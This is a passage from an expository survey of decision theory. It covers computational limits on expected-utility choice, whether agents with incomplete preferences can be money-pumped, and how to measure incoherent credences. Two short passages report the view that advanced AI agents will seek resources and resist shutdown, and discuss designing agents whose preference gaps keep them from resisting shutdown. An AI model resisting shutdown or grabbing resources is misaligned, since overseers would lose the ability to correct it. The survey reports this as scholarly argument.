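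The Hadwiger number measures how connected the decisions are. Consider a graph with one point for each decision, where a line joins two points unless the utility function is a sum of two terms, one leaving out the first decision and the other leaving out the second. The Hadwiger number is the largest number of points that can remain, all joined to one another, after deleting points or merging joined ones. In the city example it is 2, however many products there are. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of decisions.

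Camara's second theorem is that if an agent's choices are tractable and consistent with the axioms, its utility function is Hadwiger separable. Here "tractable" has a weaker meaning, because the program may use notes prepared in advance for menus of a given length. The theorem therefore needs the nonuniform exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, no program can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time, even with such notes.

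The third theorem is a partial converse that needs no unproved assumption. If a utility function is Hadwiger separable and easy to calculate, dynamic choice bracketing maximizes its expectation in polynomial time on the many-part menus, again with prepared notes. The result for symmetric agents stays the same, because either no two points are joined or every pair is.

### The choice trilemma

These theorems derive the utility function from the agent's choices. But if the agent already has an objective, such as profit, that is not Hadwiger separable, it cannot maximize that objective exactly in polynomial time. It can still satisfy the axioms by maximizing some other function, or give them up and look for choices that do reasonably well by its real objective.

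Camara's fourth theorem shows that satisfying the axioms can lower the payoff a tractable agent can guarantee. It assumes that no polynomial-time program solves 3-SAT, even with prepared notes of polynomial length. This is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP but weaker than the exponential time hypothesis. Under this assumption, for many objectives, an agent whose choices are tractable and consistent with the axioms cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff as the number of decisions grows. A tractable method that violates the axioms can guarantee at least half of that payoff.

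One such objective is √(x₁ + x₂ + …). Imagine 100 decisions and 102 equally likely states of the world. In decision i, the agent chooses between a solo option, which pays 1 only in state i, and a common option, which pays 1 only in states 101 and 102. An agent that brackets narrowly always takes the common option, since it pays twice as often. It receives 100 in two states and nothing in the others, so its objective has an expected value of 2/102 × √100, or about 0.20. Taking the common option once and the solo option 99 times pays 1 in 101 states, for an expected value of about 0.99. With 10,000 decisions, the bracketing agent gets only about 2% of the best expected value. Agents with Hadwiger separable utility functions do better on some menus. But they always ignore the connections within some large group of decisions, and Camara uses that group to build a menu on which they do badly.

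The method that guarantees half is a greedy algorithm. It takes the decisions in order. For each one, it picks the option that adds most to the expected objective given the earlier choices, falsely assuming that all later decisions will yield nothing. In the example, it takes the common option first. Taking it again would raise the objective from √1 to √2 in two states, a total gain of 0.83, while a solo option gains 1 in one state. The algorithm therefore switches to solo options and reaches 0.99, the best possible result. The guarantee holds whenever the objective never falls as the amounts rise and has diminishing returns.

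But the greedy algorithm violates continuity, because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority. Suppose A yields nothing, B yields 1 in the second decision only, and C yields 1 in the first decision only. The algorithm behaves as if A ≺ B ≺ C. Continuity then requires some lottery between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any lottery with some chance of C, however small, ranks above B because it offers a chance of a payoff in the first decision.

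Other approximation methods depart further from the axioms, so Camara rejects the view that only continuity must be given up. For the objective max(x₁, …, xₙ), a randomized algorithm guarantees about 63% of the best payoff but may choose differently each time it faces the same menu.

### Does intractability make the axioms implausible?

Bossaerts and colleagues argue more broadly that neither people nor machines can reliably find the best act, because many economic decisions resemble packing a knapsack or contain such a problem. They conclude that Savage's axioms are implausible. In an experiment they describe, participants chose which of 10 to 12 items to pack in a knapsack. About 77% found the best selection in the easiest instances, and about 7% did in the hardest.

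They argue that the as-if reading doesn't avoid the difficulty, because an agent whose choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem has solved that problem, however it makes those choices. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara gives a similar answer to the objection that people are not Turing machines. If someone could make intractable choices, we could use those choices to solve famous hard problems efficiently. This seems right. People can use a shortcut to catch a ball, but if P ≠ NP, no shortcut efficiently solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

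It is less clear that Bossaerts and colleagues are right to blame the axiom of completeness. Comparing any two knapsacks is easy, since the agent only has to add up values and weights, but finding the best of all the options is hard. An agent that packs the wrong knapsack may have complete and transitive preferences but not have found the option it prefers most.

The same distinction matters for Camara's trilemma. The greedy agent's preferences violate continuity if preferences are choices, as many economists assume. But if preferences are judgments, the agent can rank any two lotteries by the expected value of its objective, as the axioms require, and use the greedy algorithm only to search a long menu. On that view, the trilemma is about how to search and does not require the agent to give up any axiom.

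The argument from intractability is stronger when even two options are hard to compare. Bossaerts and colleagues also describe securities that pay $1 if a particular item belongs to the best selection. Whether it does is a mathematical fact, so a coherent credence is either 0 or 1, and finding out which can require solving the whole problem. Credences can also be hard to calculate under ordinary uncertainty. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) cites a 1990 proof that calculating exact probabilities in a network of related variables can be NP-hard, and a 1993 result that approximating them is not always easier. An agent that must calculate its credences this way may be unable to compare two bets in reasonable time.

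### Worst cases and typical cases

If P ≠ NP, no program is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but one may still be fast on typical instances. Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that people may never face the worst cases, and that the hardest instances of several problems lie in a narrow range. They add that little is known about everyday decisions, although many of the real-world instances researchers have studied were hard. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues more optimistically that AI and other advances have already brought most of the practical benefits that P = NP would bring.

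Camara replies with the example of a program that solves 99% of menus in a minute but takes a year on the rest. An agent with a deadline could run it for a minute and choose something suboptimal if the program hasn't finished. That may be sensible, but the agent doesn't maximize expected utility on every menu, so it is irrational by the standard definition. Camara concludes that the definition of rationality is at fault, not the definition of tractability.

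This is a good reply to anyone who treats the axioms as strict requirements. It is weaker against those who treat them as an ideal, because an agent that complies on 99% of menus comes close to it. It also doesn't show that agents usually do better by breaking the axioms. A bracketing agent gets 2% of the best payoff on menus that Camara designed to make it do badly. If such menus are rare, the agent might do as well on average as the greedy algorithm.

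A guaranteed fraction is also a questionable measure of success because it depends on the utility function's zero point, which is arbitrary. Camara sets the objective to 0 when all amounts are 0. Adding 1 to every utility in the 100-decision example would raise the bracketing agent's share from 20% to 60% without changing any choice.

Camara's answer avoids this problem. It applies to any agent whose choices are tractable and consistent with the axioms, provided that its objective is easy to calculate and the trilemma holds for that objective. Such an agent can also run the greedy algorithm and pick whichever result has the higher expected objective. It then never does worse than before on any many-part menu and does better on some, but no single utility function fits its choices. Running two programs and comparing their results takes extra time. That time doesn't count under the definition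 of tractability, but it matters to an agent with a fixed deadline, and whether the second program is worth running depends on what else the agent could have done with the time.

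## Whether an agent without complete preferences can be exploited

An agent that runs out of time may fail to rank two options that it could have ranked with more computing power. But an agent can also lack a preference between options it fully understands. The completeness axiom forbids such preferential gaps. The main argument for expecting advanced AI systems to satisfy the axiom is that an agent with gaps will accept trades that together leave it worse off.

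### Having to choose and having a preference

The economist Robert Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Like the others, it describes real people inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as a norm. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) therefore develops a version of expected utility theory that drops it. A patient choosing between 20 more years at 70% of full health and 15 more years at 90% may prefer neither treatment, without making any obvious mistake.

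The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that a choice need not reveal a preference, because people can also choose arbitrarily. Economists who identify preference with choice would disagree. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A collector who would pick either one, and might still take the album if the egg came with an extra dollar, has a preferential gap between them.

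An observer can detect this gap from choices alone. The collector always takes the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, but sometimes chooses the album over either one and sometimes doesn't. If arbitrary choice were a sign of equal utility, the album would have the same utility as the egg both with and without the dollar, which is impossible. So defining preferences by choices doesn't guarantee completeness, as long as the definition covers repeated choices from several menus.

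### Unanimity among utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that a person may be unable to decide which of two alternatives they prefer. They suggested that utility would then have several dimensions, but they never published the details. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, supplied them by representing an agent with a set U of utility functions:

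A ≼ B if and only if EUᵤ(A) ≤ EUᵤ(B) for every u in U

Here EUᵤ is the expected utility calculated with the function u. The agent prefers one option to another only if no function in the set disagrees. Suppose that two functions represent the collector:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 6 | 4 |
| Egg, minus $1 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Album | 4 | 6 |
| Painting | 4.9 | 4.9 |

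Both functions rank the egg above the egg minus a dollar, so the collector prefers the egg. They rank the egg and the album differently, so the collector has a preferential gap between those two.

The theorem covers any finite list of prizes and ranges such as all sums from $0 to $1 million. It shows that transitive preferences satisfy independence and continuity if and only if a set of continuous utility functions represents them in this way. Continuity needs rewording because, when preferences have gaps, there may be no mixture of the best and worst options that is exactly as good as the one in between. Dubra and colleagues instead require that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the lottery that the first sequence approaches is at least as good as the lottery that the second approaches.

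Aumann had looked for a single function that respects every preference and indifference the agent has. The average of the collector's two functions does this, giving 5 to both the egg and the album and 4.9 to the egg minus a dollar. But it also ranks the album above the egg minus a dollar, where the collector has no preference, so nobody could tell from the function that this preference is missing. One theorem in the 1962 paper was false as stated, and Aumann's 1964 correction repaired it with extra assumptions. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, combined the two approaches by showing that the set can be chosen so that every function in it respects all of the agent's strict preferences. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, starts from Aumann's doubt and applies the same unanimity condition to choices with quantum outcomes.

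Giving up completeness therefore leaves most of expected utility theory intact, but it has an odd consequence for gambles. A coin flip between the egg and the album has an expected utility of 5 under both functions, so the collector prefers the coin flip to the painting, but prefers neither the egg nor the album to the painting. This violates what Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, calls Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent that prefers one lottery to another should prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Complete preferences satisfy this principle, but Lederman proved that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options cannot satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence. This conflict is a reason to dislike gaps in preferences, but it doesn't show that the collector will lose anything.

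### The argument from exploitation

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues for coherent decisions by showing that incoherent ones can lead to avoidable losses. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost three apples and gained nothing. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Similarly, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible but doesn't spend as if each life had a fixed price could usually have saved more lives with the same budget.

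From such cases, Yudkowsky and others infer that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility. They add that sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies, and conclude that such agents will act as if they maximize expected utility. Many who accept this conclusion also expect such agents to seek resources and resist being shut down.

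Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But a machine far more capable than people might make only mistakes that people cannot detect, so it would still look to them like an expected utility maximizer.

For the argument to support completeness, gaps must lead to losses too. In the standard case, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, an agent prefers A to A-minus but can't compare either with B. For the collector, A is the egg, A-minus is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album. The collector starts with A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A-minus. Both trades are permissible because the collector doesn't prefer A to B, or B to A-minus. But making both leaves the collector with A-minus, when the collector could have kept A. Alice may be in the same position if she can't compare three oranges with the apples and orange she had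 before, or with those she has afterwards.

The collector could lose more than one dollar. A trader could charge a dollar for every swap, and because each payment lowers the value of both options equally, the collector would never come to prefer one to the other. A collector who decided on each offer by tossing a fair coin would lose 50 cents per offer on average.

However, the collector's preferences don't force this loss. An agent with cyclic preferences prefers every trade in its money pump, whereas the collector's preferences permit accepting or refusing each trade. Refusing either one is enough to avoid ending up with A-minus.

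### Never take less than you turned down

Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for the first step of the argument and found that none of them establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms with utility functions and don't concern losses. The Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns policies for acting on observations, and it shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all circumstances. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

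The remaining support for the axioms comes from money-pump arguments. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) asks whether otherwise rational agents who violate an axiom would pay for something they could have kept for free, even if they knew in advance what decisions they would face. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the whole defence of the axioms depends on cases like the egg and the album.

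Thornley also stresses that these arguments are not theorems, because they make substantive assumptions. But listing the assumptions as premises could turn such an argument into a theorem, so the important question is whether advanced agents would meet them. Thornley identifies one they might well not meet, which is that an agent ignores what it has already turned down. An agent could instead follow the rule of never taking an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. A collector who has traded A for B would then refuse A-minus. This doesn't go against the collector's preferences, because the collector doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

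Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could require it to act against its preferences only by excluding B, because B is worse than A, and leaving C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. But an agent that had foreseen this choice would have taken A, because both B and C are worse.

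The rule prevents losses but not missed gains. If the collector knows that the album can later be exchanged for the egg and a dollar, keeping the egg is a mistake. Commenting on *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), Thornley proposed a broader "Caprice Rule". Under this rule, the agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every utility function in its set and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

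### Petersen's result

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved that agents with gaps in their preferences can also avoid such mistakes under uncertainty. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. The proofs use a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent picks a plan that is acceptable to it at that point and that no other acceptable plan strictly dominated earlier.

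Decision theorists disagree about how a rational agent should plan, so Petersen considers three types of planner. A naive planner chooses its favourite plan anew at each step. A sophisticated planner works backwards from the choices it expects to make later. A resolute planner keeps to its first plan even if a later step goes against its preferences. With the right rule, all three are opportunistic. The result for naive planners assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it, but the result for sophisticated planners doesn't need this assumption. Preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

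These results show that gaps in preferences need not lead to dominated strategies. But the rule might fill the gaps in practice, since after giving up the egg, the collector acts as though the album were better than the egg minus a dollar. Petersen replies that choosing a plan arbitrarily doesn't create a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it has set off towards the hay, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

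The reply is less convincing when the agent meets options it had not anticipated, because earlier refusals can then decide between options that it can't compare. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for options that fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. The agent's choice then always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. The collector's options don't fall into such classes, because the collector can compare the egg with the egg minus $30, and the egg minus $30 with the album, but not the egg with the album. The limit therefore doesn't apply to gaps that a large enough payment would close.

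John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Why Not Subagents?*, objected that Petersen's agent completes its preferences at the start. It picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This fairly describes a single sequence of decisions. But the same agent, given the same options again, may pick a different plan, and there may then be no single utility function that explains both its choices and the gaps in its preferences. If the exploitation argument covered only single sequences, it would establish much less than its defenders want, since some utility function fits almost any one sequence of choices.

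### Other weak points in the argument

Even a successful money pump for completeness would not establish all four axioms, because violating continuity doesn't lead to a sure loss. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. If it also prefers A minus a penny to B, it will pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of C, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. In return, the agent eliminates a risk of C, though the price may look foolishly high for so small a risk.

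Advanced agents will probably also remain exploitable in some ways. Companies operate under strong competitive pressure, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If three members rank three projects, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Presumably either few people manage to exploit these cycles or the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

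Being exploitable harms an agent only if someone offers it the wrong series of trades, or if events happen to present one. Someone who wants to exploit the agent can also deceive or threaten it, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against that. Removing every inconsistency also takes computing power and training that could instead make the agent better at something else. This supports predicting only that competitive pressure will tend to remove the inconsistencies that often harm a bounded agent, and may leave the others in place.

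### What the rule costs a bounded agent

Thornley's rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. An expected utility maximizer doesn't need to, because it can compare its current options by their expected utilities. An agent with gaps in its preferences could avoid the need for memory by averaging the utility functions in its set and maximizing that average. The collector would then refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar without remembering the egg. This respects every preference the collector has, but it removes the gap. The objection from memory is therefore sound, but it shows only that protecting gaps can require a lot of memory. An agent with enough memory can keep its gaps without being exploited.

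Foresight is less of a problem. Wentworth points out that an agent may plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley replies that it can assign probabilities to them. Suppose the collector can trade the egg for the album, and there is a 50% chance of a later offer to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. The egg plus a dollar has a utility of 6.1 by the first function and 4.1 by the second. If the collector trades and accepts any later offer, the expected utility is 5.05 by both functions, while keeping the egg gives 6 by the first and 4 by the second. Neither course is better by both functions, so neither is a mistake. If the collector never considered that the later offer might come, it may miss a gain by keeping the egg, but agents with complete preferences also miss gains that they don't foresee.

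### Gaining by filling the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell make a different argument, that an agent with gaps can do better by its own preferences if it agrees in advance to fill them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and have three chances to exchange it for another with a randomly chosen topping. Each can veto an exchange. Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
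| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot compare either with anchovy. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree that each will give up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall effect is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni pizzas. If this happens 10% of the time, each gains 0.1 in expected utility.

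Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same kind of agreement is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can compare neither with a third. If so, agents that can commit themselves in advance have an incentive to keep filling gaps in their preferences until a utility function describes their choices. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the argument is incomplete. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make the agreement, and they must have the same expectations about which pizzas will be on offer.

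Thornley's main objection is that the gain from the agreement comes from replacing a bad rule. John and David lose out because they veto any exchange that either of them dislikes, without considering which later exchanges it might lead to. If they followed the Caprice Rule and knew which exchanges were coming, they would accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni, and the agreement would add nothing.

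Filling a gap doesn't always help a short-sighted agent either. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B, and only one choice leads to a further offer, which the agent doesn't foresee. In half of all cases, choosing B leads to an offer of A plus a dollar. In the other half, choosing A leads to an offer of B plus a dollar. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the probability that it ends up with an option it could have had with an extra dollar is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). This equals 0.5 for any p, so committing the agent to A or B doesn't change the probability. A commitment can lower it only if one offer is more likely than the other.

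In practice, some offers are usually more likely than others, so Wentworth and Lorell's argument retains some force. A training process can reward an agent for the results of a long series of decisions even if the agent considers only one decision at a time. Such a process might fill gaps in the agent's preferences because doing so improves the agent's results on the offers that are common in training. Thornley accepts that training might have this effect, but denies that it vindicates the original argument, which was that agents would have to become expected utility maximizers to avoid dominated strategies.

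Wentworth also notes that the agents in Thornley's examples are indifferent between keeping and filling the gaps in their preferences. Thornley agrees that this indifference remains a problem. An agent that can avoid losses without filling its gaps may still fill them if someone offers it a small reward. Designers who want it to keep the gaps, for instance so that it has no reason to resist being shut down, would have to give it a reason to refuse the reward.

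## Measuring and reducing incoherence

A good trading rule can keep gaps in an agent's preferences from harming it, but it can't make contradictory credences accurate. A bounded agent with credences in thousands of statements will contradict itself even if it reasons carefully. Those who treat the probability axioms as an ideal to approach therefore have to show that an agent benefits from reducing its incoherence even when it can't eliminate it.

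Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, compares an agent that cannot be fully coherent to a machinist cutting a cylinder on a lathe. No lathe produces a perfect cylinder, but the specification still matters, because it determines which of two parts is better and gives a reason to buy better tools. Getting closer to the specification is useful because a rounder part fits its machine better. For the comparison to extend to credences, there must be a way to measure how close they are to coherence, and some benefit to being closer.

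Zynda's ordering ranks agents by which parts of their credences are coherent. Zynda acknowledged that it gives a bad rating to an agent whose credences are all slightly off from coherent values. Later measures use numerical distance instead.

### The nearest coherent credences

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. One can measure the agent's error by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth value (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one) and adding the results. The error is then 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an error of 0.50 either way, so the agent could have reduced its error without knowing anything about the weather.

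A theorem originating in the philosopher James Joyce's 1998 work generalizes the example. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate in every possible situation, and no coherent credences have this defect. The theorem holds for scores that add up over statements, change continuously, and are strictly proper, meaning that an agent with credence p expects a lower error from p than from any other credence. Squared error is strictly proper, but the absolute difference between credence and truth value is not. Under that score, an agent with credence 0.7 expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1.

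De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, build their measure of incoherence from such scores. Let S(c, w) be the error of credences c in situation w. The divergence from c to some coherent credences y is the extra error that y expects c to have:

d(c, y) = the average of S(c, w) − S(y, w), weighted by the probabilities in y

The incoherence of c, written I(c), is the smallest divergence from c to any coherent credences. With squared error, the divergence is the squared distance. The coherent pair nearest to 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.5 and 0.5, so the agent's incoherence is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

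De Bona and Staffel proved, assuming among other things that the score is convex, that moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences always reduces both incoherence and error, even if the agent stops partway. Pythagoras' theorem explains why this works for squared error. An agent's credences in a claim and its negation give a point in the plane. The coherent pairs form the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the truth is one of its two ends. The squared distance from the agent's point to the truth is the squared distance to the nearest point on the line plus the squared distance from that point to the truth. Moving straight towards the line reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

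In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Staffel argues that an incoherent agent can move toward coherence in a way that also reduces its losses from Dutch books. One can measure these losses by using a linear program to find the largest sure loss as a share of the total stakes. If an agent has credence 0.6 in both a claim and its negation, it will pay $1.20 for a pair of $1 bets of which exactly one wins. Its sure loss of $0.20 is 10% of the $2 at stake. If both credences fall to 0.55, the loss is 5%. Staffel compares approaching coherence to learning a language, where every bit of progress helps, rather than to applying for a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing.

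Sure loss can miss improvements in coherence, however. An agent might have credences of 0.6 in a statement, 0.5 in its negation, and 0.9 in a logical truth. Its largest sure loss is 10% of the stakes, all of it from the logical truth. Making the other two credences coherent therefore leaves the sure loss unchanged, but it reduces the squared distance to coherence from 0.015 to 0.010.

### Less incoherent but less accurate

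The theorem only compares credences on the same straight path. The last two rows of this table are not on the path from 0.6 and 0.6:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Incoherence | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.0125 | 1.7125 |
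| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A less incoherent agent is not always more accurate. An agent with credences of 0.95 in rain and 0.1 in no rain is far less incoherent than one with 0.6 in each, but its error is more than three times as large if there is no rain. An agent that is certain of rain is perfectly coherent, but is as wrong as possible if there is no rain. However, for a range of scores, credences that are more accurate in every situation are also less incoherent.

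In a 2024 article in *Synthese*, Molinari found a link to accuracy that covers every comparison. For each set of credences f that the agent could have had instead, take the smallest reduction in error that f would bring in any situation, and then choose the f for which this is largest. Molinari proved that the result equals De Bona and Staffel's measure:

I(c) = max over f of min over w of [S(c, w) − S(f, w)]

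In the rain example, switching to 0.5 and 0.5 reduces the error by 0.02 whether or not it rains, and no other switch guarantees a larger reduction. Incoherence is therefore the amount of guaranteed accuracy that the agent gave up. This proof does not need the controversial assumption of convexity.

Concluding that less incoherent credences are always better in some respect still requires the further premise that it is better to give up less sure accuracy. Molinari supports this premise with an analogy. Someone who passes up a sure gain of 90 seems to be a worse decision maker than someone who passes up a sure gain of 1, even if the first person might end up with more. Molinari does not regard the analogy as conclusive.

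The premise is plausible, but it concerns only the error due to incoherence, which may be small. Incoherence accounts for only 0.02 of the agent's error of 0.52. The other 0.50 comes from not knowing whether it will rain, and the agent can reduce it only by learning about the weather.

### Acting on the repaired credences

Moving towards coherence reduces the total error, but it can make individual credences less accurate. If it rains, lowering the credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.5 adds 0.09 to the error for that statement. The total falls only because the error for no rain drops by 0.11. This matters when an agent acts on just one of the two credences.

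Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, discusses such a case. Joshua has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails, and he knows that the chance of heads is 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Joshua has to choose between two options:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility by the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
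| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

G has the higher expected utility if the probability of heads is below 1/3. If Joshua acts on his credence in heads, he picks G at first, then switches to F when that credence passes 1/3 on its way to 0.5. If he acts on his credence in tails, he picks F throughout, because that credence would have to exceed 2/3 to favor G and it stops at 0.5. Joshua becomes more coherent and harder to exploit, but his choice either stays the same or gets worse.

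Joshua should move towards the known chances of 0.2 and 0.8 instead. If he moves halfway there, his credences are 0.2 and 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.41. If he moves halfway to 0.5 and 0.5, the error is 0.545. Both moves cut his sure loss from 30% of the stakes to 15%, so the sure loss doesn't show which move is more accurate.

Staffel's theory evaluates people's credences from the outside and does not advise them on how to revise those credences, so the case does not refute it. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, finds this restriction a little disappointing because one aim of Staffel's book is to give an account of rationality for imperfect thinkers.

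Konek broadly accepts this approach but argues that sure loss, although it shows that credences are defective, does not measure how well they guide action. Konek proposes measuring how far the choices they recommend fall short of the best ones, averaged over the two-option decisions that the agent might face, and proves that this average is also a strictly proper score. For any incoherent credences, some coherent alternative therefore guides action better in every situation. A single path toward coherence then improves both accuracy and guidance if the scores for the two are similar enough. Konek has proved this only for a statement and its negation, and leaves open why the two scores should be similar.

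### Luck in learning

Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that a ranking by incoherence can change with the toss of a coin. Two agents, Ann and Bob, spread their credence over the possible values of θ, the chance that a coin lands tails. Coherent credences would add up to 1 over all values from 0 to 1. Ann's credence density is 1/(1 − θ) and Bob's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). They toss the coin once and multiply these densities by the probability of the result, which is Bayes' rule without the usual rescaling. Their total credences are:

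| Agent | Before the toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| Bob | π | π/2 | π/2 |

Bob is closer to coherence before the toss and after tails, but after heads Ann is perfectly coherent and Bob is not. Both responded to the evidence in the same way, so Babic thinks our verdict on which is more rational should not depend on how the coin landed.

One could reply that the agents should rescale their credences to add up to 1. Babic answers that rescaling would erase the incoherence that the measure is supposed to rank, and that no rescaling can fix Ann's credences before the toss. Rescaling does not remove the influence of luck from more ordinary cases either. Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 that a medical test will be positive, 0.06 that it will be positive and the patient ill, and 0.06 that it will be positive and the patient healthy. The last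 two should add up to 0.1. For a negative result, the corresponding credences are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, which add up correctly. The total incoherence of these six credences is about 0.0002. If the test is positive, the agent divides by 0.1 and gets credence 0.6 in illness and 0.6 in health, which is about a hundred times as incoherent. If the test is negative, the agent's new credences are coherent.

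The best defence of the measure is that it evaluates credences, not the agent that has them. After heads, Ann's credences really are coherent, even though luck made them so. On this view, a single measurement of incoherence is weak evidence of how well an agent reasons, and the more coherent of two agents today may be the less coherent one after both learn the same fact.

### When better methods are less coherent

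Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that bounded agents often have to accept more incoherence to get better judgments and decisions. One of his examples is a choice between three cars with automatic transmission:

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A simple buyer always takes the cheaper car, so their preferences are transitive. A more careful buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and compares safety instead. This buyer chooses car A over B and B over C, because the prices in each pair are close and the first car is safer, but chooses C over A, because C is $1,200 cheaper. These preferences form a cycle that a money pump can exploit.

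The careful buyer may still make better choices. Suppose each star is worth $1,000 to both buyers. After subtracting the value of the stars, A costs $15,000, B $16,100 and C $16,800, so A is the best buy and C the worst. The simple buyer picks the wrong car from every pair, while the careful buyer picks the wrong car only when choosing between A and C.

A buyer who did this subtraction would choose correctly every time and also have transitive preferences. Thorstad replies that bounded agents often can't consider all the relevant information, so they have to choose among shortcuts. This reply is not convincing for a computer comparing two features of three cars, but it is more convincing when there are many features or when finding out how an option rates on each one takes a lot of work.

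Using several methods of choosing can also produce incoherence. Suppose a shopper carefully compares muesli and granola, chooses muesli, and then buys it every week out of habit while its boxes shrink and its price rises. One week the shopper compares the two again and switches to granola. Neither cereal has changed since the week before, so this choice conflicts with the previous one. A shopper who never reconsidered would avoid the conflict but would keep buying what is now the worse cereal.

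These examples are consistent with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which compares finished credences rather than the methods that produce them, but they count against telling bounded agents to be as coherent as possible. Defenders of coherence could say that rationality in a narrow sense requires it, and concede that agents often ought to do something else. Thorstad thinks that if they insist on coherence whatever the consequences, they will struggle to explain why anyone should want to be rational in that sense. They could also treat coherence as one good to weigh against accuracy, but then they have to say how much weight it should get.

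### Repairing credences afterwards

A better reply is to choose a method for its accuracy and then make its results as coherent as possible. Thorstad is open to this, though he doubts that coherence should take complete priority even at that stage. The theorem strongly supports this reply for credences, because moving them towards the nearest coherent ones reduces the total error in every situation, whatever method produced them. The main drawback is that this takes computing time the agent could have used to gather evidence or improve the method.

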